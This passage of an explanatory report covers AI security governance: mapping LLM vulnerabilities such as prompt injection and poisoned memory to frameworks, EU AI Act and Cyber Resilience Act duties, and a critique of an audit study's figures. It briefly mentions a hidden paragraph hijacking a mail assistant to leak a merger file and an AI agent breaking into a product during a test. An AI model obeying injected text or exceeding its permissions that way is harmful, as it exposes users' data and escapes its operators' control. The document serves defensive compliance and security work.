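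An assessor could look up excessive agency in the crosswalk, find the related requirements in each framework and attach the same test result to all of them. The crosswalk can also reveal gaps. If it lists no control for poisoned memory in the framework a company relies on, the company can look for one in the other frameworks.

A mapping records someone's judgement that two texts concern the same problem. It doesn't prove that the control is in place, that it works or that it covers the whole vulnerability. Suppose a company validates every field on its web forms and passes an audit of SI-10. A mapping from prompt injection to SI-10 would then mark prompt injection as covered, even if nobody has checked the emails the company's AI system reads.

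Mappings also become less reliable when people chain them together. Prompt injection relates to input validation, and input validation relates to a rule on date formats, but checking date formats does nothing against prompt injection. The 25 frameworks are also different kinds of document. ATLAS describes attacks, so a link to it helps testers choose what to try, but a link to an article of the EU AI Act does not mean the article applies to the company's product.

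With 51 vulnerabilities and 25 frameworks, the crosswalk has 1,275 possible pairs to keep current as the documents change, so a report that uses it should record the crosswalk's date.

### Duties under EU law

Most of the documents above are voluntary unless a contract or a regulator requires them. Two EU laws impose duties directly.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. They must resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures against poisoned data and models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The general duty is broad enough to include prompt injection, although the article does not mention it.

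High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. An ordinary mail assistant is not high-risk, but it could become so if a company used it to rank job applications. Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

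Article 55 applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. They must test their models with simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that run it. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The duties fall on the model's developer, so they do not add an approval step to the company's mail assistant.

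The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital components, including software. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product has had to warn its national response team within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. Manufacturers must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security. Penalties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, and the rest of the law applies from 11 December 2027 (Constantin).

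Many AI failures fall outside the duty to report exploited vulnerabilities. The answers below are interpretations of the law's definitions.

| Event | Must the manufacturer report an exploited vulnerability? |
|---|---|
| Criminals use the hidden paragraph against customers of a commercial mail assistant | Yes |
| A researcher demonstrates the attack, and nobody has used it | No |
| The company built the assistant only for its own staff | No, because it did not put a product on the market |
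| A customer switches off a working approval step | Probably not, because the fault is in how the customer uses the product |
| The assistant sends a file to the wrong person without any attack | No, though it might count as a severe incident |
| A chatbot gives false medical advice | No |
| An AI agent breaks into a product during a test | Unclear, because the definition refers to a malicious actor |

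An assistant offered only as an online service may also fall outside the law, which covers online processing mainly when it is part of a product. For agents, the most important gap is between the product and how it is deployed. The same assistant can be harmless with read-only access and dangerous with permission to send email, and the customer often chooses which access it gets.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI product that meets the act's main security requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. This spares manufacturers a second assessment, but the conclusion that a product complies with Article 15 is reliable only if the first assessment was sound.

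### An audit of three governance frameworks

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when organisations treat general AI guidance as security guidance. It audited NIST's AI Risk Management Framework 1.0, the UK data protection regulator's AI toolkit, and ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI, and found 136 security concerns.

Between May 2023 and May 2024, five researchers read the documents line by line, looking for recommendations that could weaken security if an organisation followed them as written. Their agreement was high, at 0.84 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then rated each concern's probability from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4. Four industry experts reviewed a selection that favoured the most serious concerns, and a concern needed support from at least three of them to be kept. The researchers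 excluded 12 concerns based on the experts' answers.

Of the 136 problems, 60 were processes that a framework did not define fully, 33 were ambiguous wording, 31 concerned data protection, and 12 were controls that nobody could enforce. NIST's framework, for example, uses the term "acceptable limits" without defining it. It also calls for regular tracking without specifying how often, so two companies could both claim to comply even if one checks its assistant daily and the other once a year.

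These examples are more useful than the study's headline percentages. Madhavan and colleagues report a "compliance-security gap", which they define as the share of concerns rated high or extremely high. The percentages they publish do not match their own counts:

| Framework | Concerns | High or extremely high | Published gap | Gap calculated from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | 78 | 49 | 69.23% | 62.8% |
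| UK toolkit | 30 | 19 | 80.00% | 63.3% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 75.00% | 60.7% |

The UK toolkit still has the largest gap on the recalculated figures, but the three frameworks are almost equal. One table in the study also swaps the totals for NIST and ALTAI. A deeper problem is that the list contains only flaws the researchers found, so the percentage measures how serious those flaws are, not what share of all security risks a framework leaves unaddressed.

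Two other measures depend mostly on how the researchers sorted the concerns. The "attack vector potential index" multiplies each cause's share of the concerns by its share of the total risk, then adds the results. If the two shares are about equal, ALTAI's score is

```
(19/28)² + (5/28)² + (4/28)² ≈ 0.51
```

This matches the published figure. The score is high because 19 of ALTAI's 28 concerns have the same cause, so it is a poor measure of how easily someone could attack a system. The average "root cause vulnerability score" is even less informative because the causes' shares of the risk always add up to 1. The average is therefore 0.25 for any framework with four causes and 0.33 for ALTAI's three.

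Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only three frameworks, relied on subjective ratings, and may have missed some concerns. They also note that the UK toolkit and ALTAI were never meant to be strict security standards. They cite real incidents as illustrations, including a 2015 data breach and Microsoft's Tay chatbot of 2016, which both predate all three frameworks. NIST (2026) released a draft successor to its framework on 9 December, so the findings about version 1.0 may not apply to its replacement.

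### Compliance as evidence of security

The audit supports only the conclusion that an organisation can follow vague guidance and remain insecure. It did not examine any organisation's systems, so it cannot show whether companies that comply suffer fewer attacks than those that don't. Answering that would require comparing similar companies that do and don't comply, with the same attacks on each.

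Compliance still has some value as evidence. A company that has to document its logs may discover that it has none, and an outside auditor may notice a permission that the developers take for granted. A certificate is stronger evidence that a safeguard works if the company would have failed the audit without it. An audit that only requires a written AI policy would give the mail assistant the same result with or without an approval step, so passing it is no evidence about whether the merger file could be stolen. The approval step would change the result of an audit in which someone sends forbidden requests to the mail tool.

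Even a good test covers only one version and one set of permissions. A company buying a mail assistant should therefore ask for the test record behind the certificate, including the date, model version, connected tools, requests the tester sent and messages the software held. It should then repeat a few of those requests on its own installation, with the permissions its staff have set.
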